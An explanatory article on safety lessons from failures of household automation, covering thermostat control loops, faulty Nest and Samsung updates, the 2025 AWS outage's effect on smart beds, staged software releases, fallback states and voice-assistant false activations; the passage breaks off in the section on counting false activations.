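# Safety lessons from failures of thermostats, voice assistants and other everyday automation

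## How simple devices come to behave unpredictably

Everyday automation means household devices and programs that act without a person deciding each step, such as thermostats, smart speakers, connected refrigerators and beds, and the systems that calculate utility bills. Most follow fairly simple programs, but they have left homes cold in winter, spoiled food, sent private conversations to outsiders and charged customers money they did not owe. People who know exactly what a machine's program does can still fail to foresee what the machine will do in a particular place. Writers on artificial intelligence treat these household failures as small cases of that problem, which also concerns far more capable systems.

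### The thermostat as a feedback loop

The thermostat is the simplest example because it has so few parts. A sensor measures the room's temperature. A controller, the part of a system that selects an action based on its inputs, compares the measurement with the setpoint, or target temperature, say 20 °C. A relay, an electrically operated switch, then turns the heating on or off. The room warms or cools, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the result of each action becomes an input to the next. A boiler on a simple timer has no feedback loop, so it runs on schedule even when the house is already warm.

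In its crudest form the rule is to heat below the setpoint and stop above it. A University of Edinburgh course page, *Operation of the Control Loop*, points out the drawback: the temperature stays close to the target, but the heater goes on and off so rapidly that the switch wears out. *Relay Control*, a university text on the same subject, calls this "chattering" and names noisy sensors as one of its causes. The usual cure is a band around the setpoint. If S is the setpoint, T the measured temperature and d the distance from the setpoint to either edge of the band, the controller follows these instructions:

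- if T is at or below S − d, switch the heating on;
- if T is at or above S + d, switch it off;
- otherwise, leave the heating as it is.

For home heating, *Relay Control* gives a typical d, the gap between the setpoint and each switching temperature, of 0.5 to 1 °F. With a setpoint of 20 °C and an assumed d of 0.5 °C, the heating comes on when the room cools to 19.5 °C and runs until it reaches 20.5 °C. At 20 °C the heating may be on or off, depending on which of those two temperatures the room reached last, so someone who knows only the rule and the current temperature cannot tell whether it is on.

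The US National Bureau of Standards' *Low-Voltage Room Thermostat Performance* (1983) treats the mechanical thermostat as one component in a loop with the heating plant, the building and the weather. The thermostat's switch responds to the temperature of its sensor, which lags behind the air temperature with a typical time constant of around 15 minutes. Most models also contain an "anticipator", a small heater that warms the sensor while the furnace runs. The resulting slight error in the sensor's reading keeps the room temperature steadier, because the heating shuts off before the room overshoots.

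The laboratory criticized the industry's standard test, which assumed a fixed relationship between heating plant, building and weather and covered only three load conditions. Its results could not be used to predict how a thermostat would interact with a more realistic building. The researchers instead measured four properties of the thermostat itself, including sensor lag, and fed them into a computer simulation that could vary the building and the load. They checked the simulation against four commercial thermostats.

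Voice assistants and AI agents run a loop similar to a thermostat's, but its parts are less precisely defined. A voice assistant's software monitors the microphone for a wake word such as "Alexa". Once it detects one, the vendor's servers convert the speech that follows into text, match the text to a request such as sending a message, and carry out the request, sometimes after a spoken question to the user. An AI agent uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, to choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools. The agent's goal is stated in ordinary language instead of as a number like a thermostat's setpoint. Each action begins with a tool call, a structured request for other software to do something, such as open a file or change a thermostat's setting. The result comes back as text, and the model selects the next call.

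### Deployment context and Simon's ant

The 1983 researchers needed to know about the building and the weather to predict what a thermostat would do. Both are part of the thermostat's deployment context, which is everything around a device that affects what it does or the results of its actions. For a household device, that means the building, the people in it, the network, the season, other devices and the vendor's servers.

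In a 1969 book, the American social scientist and computing pioneer Herbert Simon gave a well-known illustration of how simple rules can produce complex behaviour. One chapter, *The Psychology of Thinking*, opens with an ant crossing a beach. The ant climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe, and a friend who saw only the drawing might mistake it for the track of a skier or of a boat sailing upwind. But the ant is following a few simple rules for getting home, and Simon writes that the path's "complexity is really a complexity in the surface of the beach". He suggests imagining an ant-sized machine with a handful of such rules, and asks how different its behaviour would be. He proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that quite simple properties of the creature, together with its surroundings, account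 for what it does.

Two identical thermostats, one in a draughty farmhouse and the other in a flat between heated neighbours, will switch on and off in very different patterns, and nearly all of the difference comes from the buildings. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 3rd ed., 1996) similarly argues that whether an artifact serves its purpose depends on the purpose, the artifact and the place where it works. A sundial is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston, and of no use during the Arctic winter.

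Simon's example of a bridge is a more complete guide to failure than his example of an ant on a beach, because the ant copes with its surroundings. Under ordinary traffic a bridge behaves simply as a level surface, and only an overload reveals the properties of its materials. Many devices fail in the same way. The program contains a latent fault, a defect that causes no visible failure until some condition is met, and an unusual night or household supplies the condition. Explaining the failure then requires knowing about both the defect and the surroundings.

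Even a careful engineer may not foresee everything a thermostat will do, although it does only what its program tells it to do. Simon accepts that computers in general only follow their programs, but argues that people may find it very hard to work out what follows even from correct premises. He was discussing computer simulation and used the example of weather, where the basic equations are known but nobody can see their combined effect without a long calculation. A thermostat's rules are far shorter, but its behaviour also depends on wiring, draughts, batteries and the habits of users the engineer has never met.

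### Wrong program, wrong input, unplanned situation

When a device does something harmful, the cause may be its program, the information it receives, or circumstances that nobody had considered. These can look identical to the user. A thermostat, for example, can leave a house cold for any of these reasons.

Sometimes a device misbehaves because its program is wrong. In the winter of 2015–16, a software bug drained the battery of some Nest thermostats, as the technology columnist Nick Bilton described in an article NDTV reprinted as *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*. The heating would have stopped even with a perfect sensor in an ordinary house, so the repair is to correct the code.

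In other cases, a correct program receives wrong input. Suppose the afternoon sun warms a thermostat's sensor to 24 °C while the air in the room is at 17 °C. The controller correctly applies its rule to the false reading and keeps the heating off. Rewriting the rule would not help much, but moving the thermostat would, as would adding a second sensor to reveal the discrepancy.

The hardest failures to prevent are those where the program and the input are both correct but nobody planned for the situation. Suppose a family lights a wood stove in the hall where the thermostat hangs. The thermostat correctly reads 22 °C and switches off the heating, as designed, while the water pipes in a distant bathroom freeze. The design assumed that the hall's temperature represented the whole house, which was reasonable before the stove was installed. Testing the thermostat would reveal no fault, so somebody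 has to notice the assumption and change the installation, for instance by putting a sensor near the pipes.

Some failures fit more than one category. An Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, once mistook background conversation for a series of commands and sent a recording of it to one of the family's contacts. This was a wrong input if misheard words count as a false reading. It was also an unplanned situation, since speech recognition always makes some errors and here several of them happened to form a series of commands. The classification matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Better recognition would address the wrong input, and a stricter confirmation before sending anything would address the unplanned situation.

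### One fault in two houses

Deployment context affects the harm as well as the behaviour, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose that a heating controller dies when it is 20 °C indoors and −10 °C outside. Its fallback state, meaning what a device does when it loses power, network or valid input, is to leave the heating off. The house then cools according to

T(t) = T_out + (T_in − T_out)e^(−t/τ)

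where T(t) is the indoor temperature after t hours, T_in the indoor temperature at the start and T_out the temperature outside. The time constant τ describes how slowly the building loses heat: after τ hours, the gap between indoors and outdoors has shrunk to about 37 per cent of its first size. Let τ be 40 hours, which is an assumption, like every other figure in this example. The indoor temperature reaches 0 °C when

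0 = −10 + 30e^(−t/40)

so that e^(−t/40) = 1/3, and t = 40 × ln 3, or about 44 hours.

In an occupied house, somebody notices long before that. According to NDTV, Bilton's family had set their thermostat to 70 °F. When a crying baby woke them at 4 a.m., the thermometer in the child's room read 64 °F. In the model house, a fall of that size, about 3.3 °C, takes a little under five hours. The family puts on sweaters, restarts the heating or calls a repairman.

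Now suppose the owners are away for the weekend and the controller fails at eight on Friday evening. The house reaches freezing point at about four on Sunday afternoon. Water expands as it freezes and can burst a pipe. Pipes in outside walls may freeze earlier because they are colder than the rooms. If the owners had turned the heating down to 15 °C before leaving, the house would reach freezing point in about 37 hours instead of 44. The defect is the same as in the occupied house, but burst pipes may now ruin the floors.

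The weather and the building change the deadline too. This table gives the hours from failure to 0 °C indoors, starting from 20 °C.

| Assumed outdoor temperature | τ = 20 hours | τ = 40 hours | τ = 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 °C | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| −10 °C | 22 | 44 | 88 |
| −20 °C | 14 | 28 | 55 |

With the same dead controller, the house takes 14 hours to freeze in one row and eight days in another. If it is 5 °C outside, the house never freezes, and in July the owner may not discover the fault for months. The simplified formula gives the whole house one temperature, holds the weather constant and ignores sunshine, cooking and body heat, most of which would slow the cooling. Even so, a manufacturer couldn't rate the severity of this fault from the code alone, because it would also need to know about winters and holidays.

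### MITRE's "AI Fails"

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has used household failures like these to teach AI developers. Its *AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them* (2020) describes 20 types of failure and 16 lessons, and defines "AI" broadly enough to include older and simpler automation "whose lessons are still applicable". The category on AI meeting the real world includes two home devices. The dead battery of an early smart thermostat is listed under "Sensing Is Believing", with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and a phone whose fingerprint lock opened for anyone once its owner had fitted a $3 screen protector. The Echo recording is listed under "Insecure AI", with hotel-room cameras that hackers could watch through.

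MITRE attaches eight lessons to the first heading and nine to the second, and seven lessons appear under both. "Plan to Fail" and "Make Our Assumptions Explicit" fit the two devices best. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), a shorter version of the paper, divides planning to fail into preventing failures, moderating their effects and recovering from them. Prevention means relying less on the automated system or removing single points of failure, as in airliners with three independent flight computers. Moderation means capping extreme outcomes and alerting people. Recovery means working out beforehand which other systems a failure would affect, whether backups exist and how users are likely to react.

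In the model house, a mechanical thermostat wired in parallel and set to 5 °C would be enough to keep the pipes from freezing. An alarm set to go off at 12 °C would sound after about 12 hours, leaving a neighbour with a key about 31 hours to act, provided the alarm did not run on the same dead battery.

To make assumptions explicit, MITRE recommends that developers use standard templates to record what a system is for and what they took for granted, and that they consult users and affected people early enough to act on the answers. A thermostat's template might have included the assumption that "someone will notice within a day". Writing that down could prompt developers to ask what happens when the house is empty.

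The two cases are better as illustrations than as evidence. MITRE gives each a sentence or two, cites one press article for each, and loses some detail. It lists the thermostat failure under faulty sensors and faulty interpretation of their data, but in Bilton's account a software bug drained the battery. It says the Echo sent the recording to "a random user", but KIRO 7's *Woman says her Amazon device recorded private conversation* (2018), a local television report, identifies the recipient as one of the husband's employees, who was in the family's contact list. Applying lessons from these devices to modern AI also relies on analogy, and MITRE itself names two differences. Developers update AI systems and their data all the time, and while an engineer can read a thermostat's rule, even the designers of an AI model may not know which factors drive its decisions.

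### What incident records can support

Nearly all public knowledge of household failures comes from press reports and from incident databases, which collect such reports. These sources can show that a failure happened and sometimes the order in which things went wrong. They cannot give a failure rate because they don't include the number of devices in use. In a hypothetical case, 500 failures would be one device in a hundred if the maker had sold 50,000, but one in ten thousand if it had sold five million. Higginbotham (2016), writing in *Fortune*, counted Bilton among "a select few people" with the Nest glitch, while Bilton wrote of an "untold number" of customers. Amazon told KIRO 7 that the Portland recording was "an extremely rare occurrence" but gave no figure.

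The numerator, the number of failures, is also uncertain. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel of six stages that an event must pass to enter a database: someone detects the harm, someone recognises it as a failure of AI, a record survives, the record reaches a person who reports it, the database picks up the report, and the event fits the database's definitions. Biases at these stages multiply. If, for illustration, a strange and funny failure has a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage and a dull one has a 50 per cent chance, about 53 per cent of the funny failures reach the database, against 1.6 per cent of the dull ones. Two equally common problems would then appear in a ratio of 34 to 1. A speaker that sends a private conversation to an employee makes a better story than a thermostat that overheats a flat by one degree all winter,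 though the thermostat's fault may cost more people more money.

Researchers who work with these databases describe the same bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources over-represent acute and alarming events and undercount harms that build up slowly. The sources also over-represent certain places and companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9 per cent of incidents in one large collection came from the United States, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that large actors in the English-speaking world receive too much weight. The number of reports attached to an incident is also a poor guide to its importance. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) traces many of those reports to single prolific volunteers, one of whom stopped searching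 when the articles contained nothing new or time ran out.

Classifying incidents introduces further errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI automatically. OECD's *Google Continues Data Collection from Discontinued Nest Thermostats, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2025) lists one report about the end of support for old Nest thermostats as an "AI Incident" and another only as complementary information. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* covers smart beds that overheated or froze in position in October 2025. It relies on three items, including a post by the manufacturer's chief executive, and doesn't state how many beds were affected. An automated classification in the entry gives "AI" as the main cause, although the entry's description attributes the trouble to an outage at Amazon's cloud service.

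Few of these failures have a root-cause report, which traces a failure back through each contributing step. Public databases contain no activity logs, system details or information about the tools involved, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), so they are more useful for identifying broad categories of failure than precise causes. Companies may have the missing records but keep them internal. The family in Portland told KIRO 7 that Amazon's engineers went through the logs and confirmed what had happened, but the public received only a few sentences from a spokeswoman.

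## Updates and server outages that disable working devices

A connected device can stop working even when nothing in the house has changed, because its maker sent it a faulty update or a server it depends on went down. Worn-out parts fail in one house at a time, but a bad update or server outage can disable thousands of devices in a night, and their owners can rarely do much about it.

### Nest thermostats in January 2016

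In December 2015, Nest Labs sent a faulty software update to its thermostats, which owners could adjust from their phones. Li's *Nest software bug shuts down smart thermostats for many customers* identifies the update as version 5.1.3 or later. The thermostats worked normally for about two weeks. In January, the bug drained their batteries and shut them down, stopping the heating just as temperatures plunged across much of the United States. Matt Rogers, Nest's co-founder and vice president for engineering, told Bilton that the December update was to blame, in a *New York Times* column reprinted by NDTV.

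Rogers gave no reason for the two-week delay, but a slow battery drain could explain it. Suppose that a thermostat's battery holds 500 milliamp-hours and used to stay charged, but the new software drains it by a net 1.5 milliamps. A full battery would then last 500 ÷ 1.5, or about 333 hours, which is just under 14 days. After a week-long test, the battery would be about half full and the heating would still work. An engineer who plotted the charge level would see it falling by about 7 per cent a day, but one who only checked whether the thermostat worked would pass the update, about a week before the battery ran out.

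The repair required somebody to be in the house. Nest's procedure had nine steps, which included taking the thermostat off the wall, charging it through a USB cable for 15 minutes, putting it back, pressing a series of buttons and charging it again for at least an hour. Nest offered to send an electrician to customers who couldn't do this. Neither option was much use to the owner who tweeted, "I'm traveling. Called nest. Known problem. No resolution." People with weekend homes worried about burst pipes, and the earlier cooling calculation shows that their worry was reasonable.

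Nest's one published figure is easy to misread. Bilton wrote that, by the company's account, the issue "had since been fixed for 99.5 percent of its customers". So the number measures repairs. It is not the share of thermostats that escaped the bug, and it gives no clue to how many failed. The wording also leaves open whether "its customers" means every Nest owner or only those with the fault. If Nest had a million owners and the figure covered all of them, 5,000 households were still waiting for a fix. If it covered only 20,000 owners whose thermostats had failed, 100 were waiting. (The million and the 20,000 are assumptions.)

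The reports also differ on which models had the fault. Higginbotham wrote that only second-generation thermostats had it, while Li wrote that all three generations did. Nothing in the column shows which account is correct.

Even the manufacturer can struggle to find the cause of a fault. In December 2015 Higginbotham's Nest began raising its setpoint from 68 to 76 °F in the middle of the night. Nest blamed its link with her garage-door opener, although the opener's maker, Chamberlain, confirmed that its product could not change the temperature. She disconnected the opener, but a few nights later the house overheated again. Nest then blamed her fitness tracker, and the trouble stopped after she disconnected that too. Nest also told another owner that an app made by Charlie Wood's company was causing the same problem. The app could only read the thermostat's temperature, and a Nest engineer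 later agreed with Wood that it couldn't be the cause. The head of Nest's partner programme acknowledged a fault in the company's servers that made problems with partner devices hard to pinpoint. Following Nest's advice meant disconnecting at least one device that wasn't at fault. However, these accounts come from a handful of owners, and the end of the overheating in Higginbotham's house does not prove that the tracker caused it.

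### Samsung refrigerators and Hue hubs in 2026

In September 2026, a Samsung software update immediately stopped some refrigerators in South Korea from cooling. Owners had installed it after receiving a notification in SmartThings, the company's smart-home app. According to TechSpot's *Samsung confirms faulty update bricked its smart refrigerators, promises an emergency fix*, these refrigerators also lost power, went offline and displayed an update error on their touchscreens. Other owners reported that interior lights stayed off and automatic doors no longer opened.

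In a notice on its Korean customer forum on 23 September, Samsung said that an error had occurred the previous day "during the testing process" for a refrigerator update, and that some customers' machines had abnormal power and screens (quoted in translation in Simons, 2026, *Samsung accidentally freezes its smart fridges with a software update*). A company official told the Korean reporter 권 (2026, *삼성전자 "냉장고 SW 오배포 즉각 중단…추석 고객 불편 최소화"*) that Samsung had sent the software to customers by mistake on the afternoon of 22 September and stopped distributing it as soon as it recognised the error. Samsung has not explained how test software could reach customers' refrigerators.

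Stopping the distribution protected owners who had not yet installed the update, but did not help those who had. The Korean news site NewsTomato reported in *삼성냉장고 업데이트 후 작동 중단…추석 앞두고 '날벼락'* (2026) that some of them unplugged their refrigerators and plugged them in again, or switched the circuit breaker off and on, without success. Owners also said technicians had replaced the main circuit board, which suggests that at least some refrigerators could not recover by downloading corrected software.

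The date made the losses worse because Korean families buy large amounts of fresh food for Chuseok, the harvest festival, which fell on Friday 25 September. One owner wrote of throwing away 20 kg of food. Another lost much less by moving everything into a kimchi refrigerator, a second appliance that many Korean homes have. Samsung promised free repairs, set a deadline of 24 September and said it would contact customers who had not yet reported a fault. When NewsTomato published its report, the company was still considering whether to pay for the food. Samsung has not said how many refrigerators were involved.

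Earlier that summer, an update disabled some Hue Bridge Pro units, the hubs that connect Philips Hue smart lights. Philips released the firmware in early June and described it as "several small changes", according to Ars Technica's *Firmware update bricks Hue Bridge Pro devices; Philips gives free replacements* (2026). By late June, customers were reporting that their hubs showed a red light and no longer responded.

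### Releasing an update in stages

An update installs the same new code on many devices, so a fault in that code can make them all fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose a company has a million thermostats in use and 1 per cent break down each year through ordinary wear. A repair service can plan for those 10,000 failures, which average about 27 a day. If a faulty update disabled 1 per cent of the thermostats in one night, the company would face 10,000 failures at once, which could overwhelm its support lines.

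Companies usually guard against faulty updates by releasing them in stages. They send the update to a small group of devices first and extend the release if no trouble appears. The waiting time matters as much as the size of the group. Suppose a company starts with 1 per cent of its devices and expands steadily to 100 per cent over seven days. If a fault appears 14 days after installation, roughly as in the Nest case, the first devices fail a week after the rollout is complete, when the company can no longer withhold the update from any device.

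If the company instead holds the release at 1 per cent for 21 days, the first failures appear while only 10,000 devices have the update, and engineers have another week to collect reports, recognise a pattern and stop the release. The table also shows shorter holds. In each case, the release then expands steadily from 1 to 100 per cent over seven days, and all the figures use the same assumptions.

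| Days held at 1% | Devices with the fault if the company stops on day 14 | If it stops on day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | about 576,000 | about 859,000 |
| 14 | 10,000 | about 293,000 |
| 21 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A seven-day hold achieves nothing here. A 14-day hold works only if the company reacts on the day of the first failure. If it reacts two days later, another 283,000 devices fail. Nobody knows in advance how long a latent fault will take to appear, so engineers have to estimate it from the slowest processes that affect the device, such as a battery running down, memory filling up or a change of season.

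The first group of devices to receive an update must also resemble the rest. Ten thousand thermostats in Florida would reveal little about a fault that needs a hard frost, and a group of new models would miss a fault confined to older hardware. Even a representative group can miss a rare fault. If a defect disables one device in 10,000, a group of 10,000 will contain one failure on average, but has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A full release to a million devices would then disable about 100 of them.

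The main objection to slow releases is that they delay security fixes. Once a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old software with the new and work out what the flaw was. A 21-day hold then leaves 990,000 devices open to attack for three extra weeks. Whether that is worse than the risk of a faulty update depends on two numbers. Let q be the probability that the update contains a serious fault which the hold would catch, and a the probability that attackers break into any given unprotected device on a given day. If a break-in and a dead device do equal harm, holding the release is worthwhile when

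q > 21a

approximately, for small values of a. With an assumed q of 1 per cent, the hold pays off as long as attackers reach fewer than about one device in 2,100 each day. For a flaw that nobody has yet exploited, that is likely. For one that criminals are already using on a large scale, the company should release the fix quickly and accept some risk of breaking things. The harms are seldom equal, either. A dead thermostat in January may be worse than a hacked one, while with a door lock it could easily be the other way round.

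A company can avoid much of the conflict by sending security fixes separately from other changes. A small patch to one component is easier to test than a bundle of new features, and "several small changes" to a lighting hub can wait three weeks. Staging would not have prevented Samsung's error, though, because the company never meant to release that software. Preventing that kind of error requires a safeguard that keeps test software off customers' devices. For instance, refrigerators could reject any software that lacks a separate approval for public release.

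### The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025

Devices that depend on the same server may also all fail together, without any change to their own software. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies, including makers of household devices. Its Northern Virginia region broke down on the night of 19 October 2025, Pacific time, and did not fully recover until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives a detailed account of the root cause, which is unusual for failures that affect the home.

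The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which converts a name into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS keeps these entries current automatically. A component called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists which machines should receive traffic, and another, the Enactor, puts the plan into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate locations, so that the loss of one does not stop the work. That night two of them interfered with each other:

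1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and started to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of these quickly to every address.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it made no other.
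4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. The old plan, now in force, was among them.

The deletion left DynamoDB's directory entry empty, and from 11:48 p.m. programs could not find the database. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand. They identified the source of the outage within 50 minutes and restored the entry by 2:25 a.m. Connections recovered by 2:40.

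The outage nevertheless lasted until 2:20 in the afternoon, because the first failure had set off others. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with them while the database was unavailable. When it tried to reconnect to all of them, the attempts took so long that they expired and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Later that morning, automatic health checks began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks failed, which took healthy equipment out of service until engineers switched off part of the automation.

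AWS used redundant Enactors to protect against the failure of any one of them. Suppose three components each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in a million. If they also share a defect that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping them all, a joint failure becomes about a thousand times more likely. The AWS case was worse than this example because redundancy helped cause the failure. The defect needed two Enactors working at the same time.

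Using a region far from Virginia did not always protect customers either. A defect in Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, made it look up users' groups in the Virginia region. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region whose logins relied on that lookup could not run queries. A household device may have a chain of several such dependencies, and its owner has no way to discover them.

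### Beds that kept their last setting

Eight Sleep sells the Pod, a mattress cover that controls the bed's temperature and works with a motorised base that can raise the sleeper's head. Prices start at about $2,000. During the AWS outage, some beds were stuck on full heat and others in a sitting position, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*. One woman had to unplug her bed.

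The buttons in the phone app had no effect because the app needed an internet connection to change the bed's temperature or angle, and Eight Sleep had provided no way to do it offline. Customers reported that their beds stayed on whatever settings had been active, according to The Verge's *Eight Sleep adds ‘outage mode’ to smart beds*, and the entry in the AI Incident Database is consistent with this. Some press accounts describe beds that heated up uncontrollably, but a bed stuck on a warm setting for hours would feel much the same to the person in it.

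The Pod's subscription feature, Autopilot, adjusts temperature and elevation through the night as the sleeper moves between phases of sleep. The analysis runs on the company's servers. Keeping the last setting during an outage therefore suits the Pod less well than a device whose settings rarely change. A temperature that Autopilot chose for one part of the night could continue until morning, and a base that somebody had raised to read could stay raised.

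Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised, and on 22 October, two days after the outage, the company announced a remedy. Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes a Backup Mode in which the phone connects directly to the bed over Bluetooth. Owners can turn the Pod on or off, set the temperature by hand, lower the base flat, stop sounds, and dismiss or snooze an alarm. The bed stores its sleep data and sends them to the servers later. Autopilot does not work in this mode, owners cannot set new alarms, and the bedtime schedule does not run, so a Pod that is off when the servers fail stays off until somebody turns it on.

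Backup Mode has two limits. A Pod enters it automatically after five minutes without Wi-Fi, but in a cloud outage Eight Sleep's staff must notice the problem, possibly in the middle of the night, and enable the mode for the affected beds. Backup Mode also restores control without changing what the bed does on its own, so a sleeper who is too hot must still wake up, find the phone and turn the heat down. The company released the mode gradually through a firmware update that covered cloud outages first and left Wi-Fi failures for a second version.

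### Choosing a fallback state

Before Backup Mode, the Pod's fallback was to keep doing what it was already doing. A designer could also have made it switch off or return to a safe default, such as a mild temperature, but none of these options is right for every device.

| Device | Keep the last setting | Switch off | Return to a safe default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | Good if the thermostat still measures the room; otherwise the house may overheat or freeze | Cannot overheat the house, but pipes may freeze | A moderate setpoint, say 16 °C, protects people and pipes but needs a working sensor |
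| Heated bed | May leave a sleeper too hot for hours | Bed drifts to room temperature, which is usually harmless | Mild warmth is comfortable, but a base that moves by itself may hurt someone |
| Refrigerator | Good if the machine still measures its own temperature | Food spoils | A factory setting of about 4 °C keeps most food safe |

"Keep the last setting" can mean two very different things for a heater. If the device keeps the last setpoint and continues to measure the room temperature, it can still regulate the heating, and the owner loses only remote control. If it keeps the last switch position, nothing regulates the temperature. Suppose the heating sticks on while it is 5 °C outside, in a house where full power can hold the rooms 40 °C above the outdoor temperature. The rooms will warm towards 45 °C. If they start at 20 °C and have the 40-hour time constant from the earlier example,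 they reach about 26 °C after 12 hours and 31 °C after a day. All of these values are assumptions. If the switch had stuck off, the house would have cooled instead, so the result depends on when the failure happens.

Switching off is close to the worst way for a refrigerator to respond to a fault, although it is the natural response for most electrical equipment. If the temperature sensor fails, running the compressor on a fixed timetable would be better, even though it might freeze some vegetables. In a heated, adjustable bed, the heating can safely shut off, but the base should probably stay where it is until someone presses a button, because an arm or a pet may be underneath. The right fallback also depends on the household. A thermostat default of 16 °C wastes fuel in an empty cottage and may be too cold for a newborn baby.

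A fallback state also has to work during the fault that triggers it. Nest's thermostats could not switch to any fallback state once their batteries were flat. Samsung's refrigerators would have needed cooling controls that the faulty update could not disable, for example on a separate circuit with its own simple program. A mechanical thermostat works without batteries or software. One Nest owner in San Francisco bought one for about $25 after more than an hour on hold with technical support.

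AWS had a well-planned fallback, but it did not account for invalid data. When the Virginia region broke down, the website where customers report problems moved to another region, as intended. The site checks customers' accounts with a separate system, and was designed to skip the check if that system failed to respond successfully. That night the system responded with invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A home device can have the same weakness. A thermostat that reverts to 16 °C when it loses contact with its server would still carry out a corrupted command to hold 0 °C, unless it also rejected settings outside a sensible range.

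## Voice assistants that hear commands nobody gave

A voice assistant can act on invalid input even when its servers and software are working normally. Its microphone picks up every conversation in the room, and now and then a phrase sounds enough like the wake word to activate it. These false activations, in which the assistant starts to listen or act when nobody addressed it, usually last a few seconds, but occasionally the assistant carries out a command that nobody gave.

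### From microphone to action

A smart speaker analyses sound continuously but should upload it only after detecting the wake word. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, traced the process inside a first-generation Amazon Echo by taking control of its software and decrypting its traffic:

1. A small program on the speaker, the wake-word detector, gives the incoming sound a score between 0 and 1. The score expresses how certain the program is that it has found the wake word.
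2. If the score is above 0.57, the speaker lights up and starts sending audio to Amazon, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word.
3. Amazon's server looks for the wake word again with a more powerful program. If it finds none, it orders the speaker to stop.
4. If the server does find the wake word, it transcribes the speech that follows and guesses the intent, meaning the kind of request the words express.
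5. The server sends back a spoken answer or carries out the request.

The server checks for the wake word again to make up for the speaker's limited hardware. The detector for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 MB, and detection used about half of the processor's time. Amazon added the server check in May 2017, and Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple, Google and Microsoft used one too. The Echo still uploads at least one or two seconds of stray speech before the server can reject it. If the server also mistakes the speech for the wake word, the upload can easily last 10 seconds or more.

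### Missed calls and false activations

No threshold perfectly separates the wake word from other sounds. "Commuter", spoken clearly beside the speaker, may score higher than "Computer" mumbled from across a noisy kitchen. A higher threshold prevents more false activations but makes the assistant miss more genuine uses of the wake word, and a lower one does the reverse. While the Echo plays music or handles a call, its threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.43, presumably because the other sound makes the wake word harder to detect. This also raises the risk of false activation.

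The detector has to be extremely accurate because it makes so many decisions. Suppose it judges one-second windows of sound for 16 hours a day, or 57,600 windows. If it wrongly accepted 1 per cent of them, it would wake 576 times a day. To wake wrongly only once a day, it could accept no more than 1 in 57,600, and it must still respond when a cold changes its owner's voice.

Adding a second detector can reduce false activations without missing many more genuine calls. *A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices* (2017) describes a small first stage that wakes a larger one only a few times per hour, even during continuous speech. Checking that the voice belongs to the phone's owner then cuts false activations by a factor of 5 to 10, and raises the share of genuine calls missed by less than one percentage point. A smart speaker can't easily use this check, since guests are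 supposed to be able to use the speaker too. Waiting for more sound also helps. In *Progressive Voice Trigger Detection* (2020), a system that combined an early score with a later one missed 66 per cent fewer genuine calls than the early score alone, with false alarms held to one per 100 hours, though the average delay rose by 17 per cent.

The same trade-off occurs after transcription. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), a Samsung study, tested a filter that uses the transcript, sound features and context to estimate how likely it is that nobody addressed the assistant. The data came from a commercial assistant and included 1,309 false activations. The table shows the filter's errors on those and on 2,258 genuine requests that had some difficulty, such as background noise or unclear pronunciation.

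| Confidence required to block a request | Genuine requests blocked | False activations let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 21.0% | 44.7% |
| 0.90 | 10.9% | 74.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.2% | 97.2% |

A filter that blocks almost no genuine requests therefore stops almost no false ones. The researchers added a memory of how users had reacted to earlier mistakes, such as by saying "stop" or repeating a request. At the 0.90 setting, this reduced both errors, to 6.5 and 59.3 per cent. At 0.85, it blocked far fewer genuine requests but let more false activations through, so part of the gain came from a more lenient filter. Saraswat and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they had also used some of the test cases to create the patterns in the memory.

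### Counting false activations

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows to seven smart speakers in an insulated cabinet, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up, and the researchers searched the subtitles to exclude cases where somebody had said the wake word. They also compared the camera's record with network traffic and, for Amazon and Google, with the companies' activation logs.

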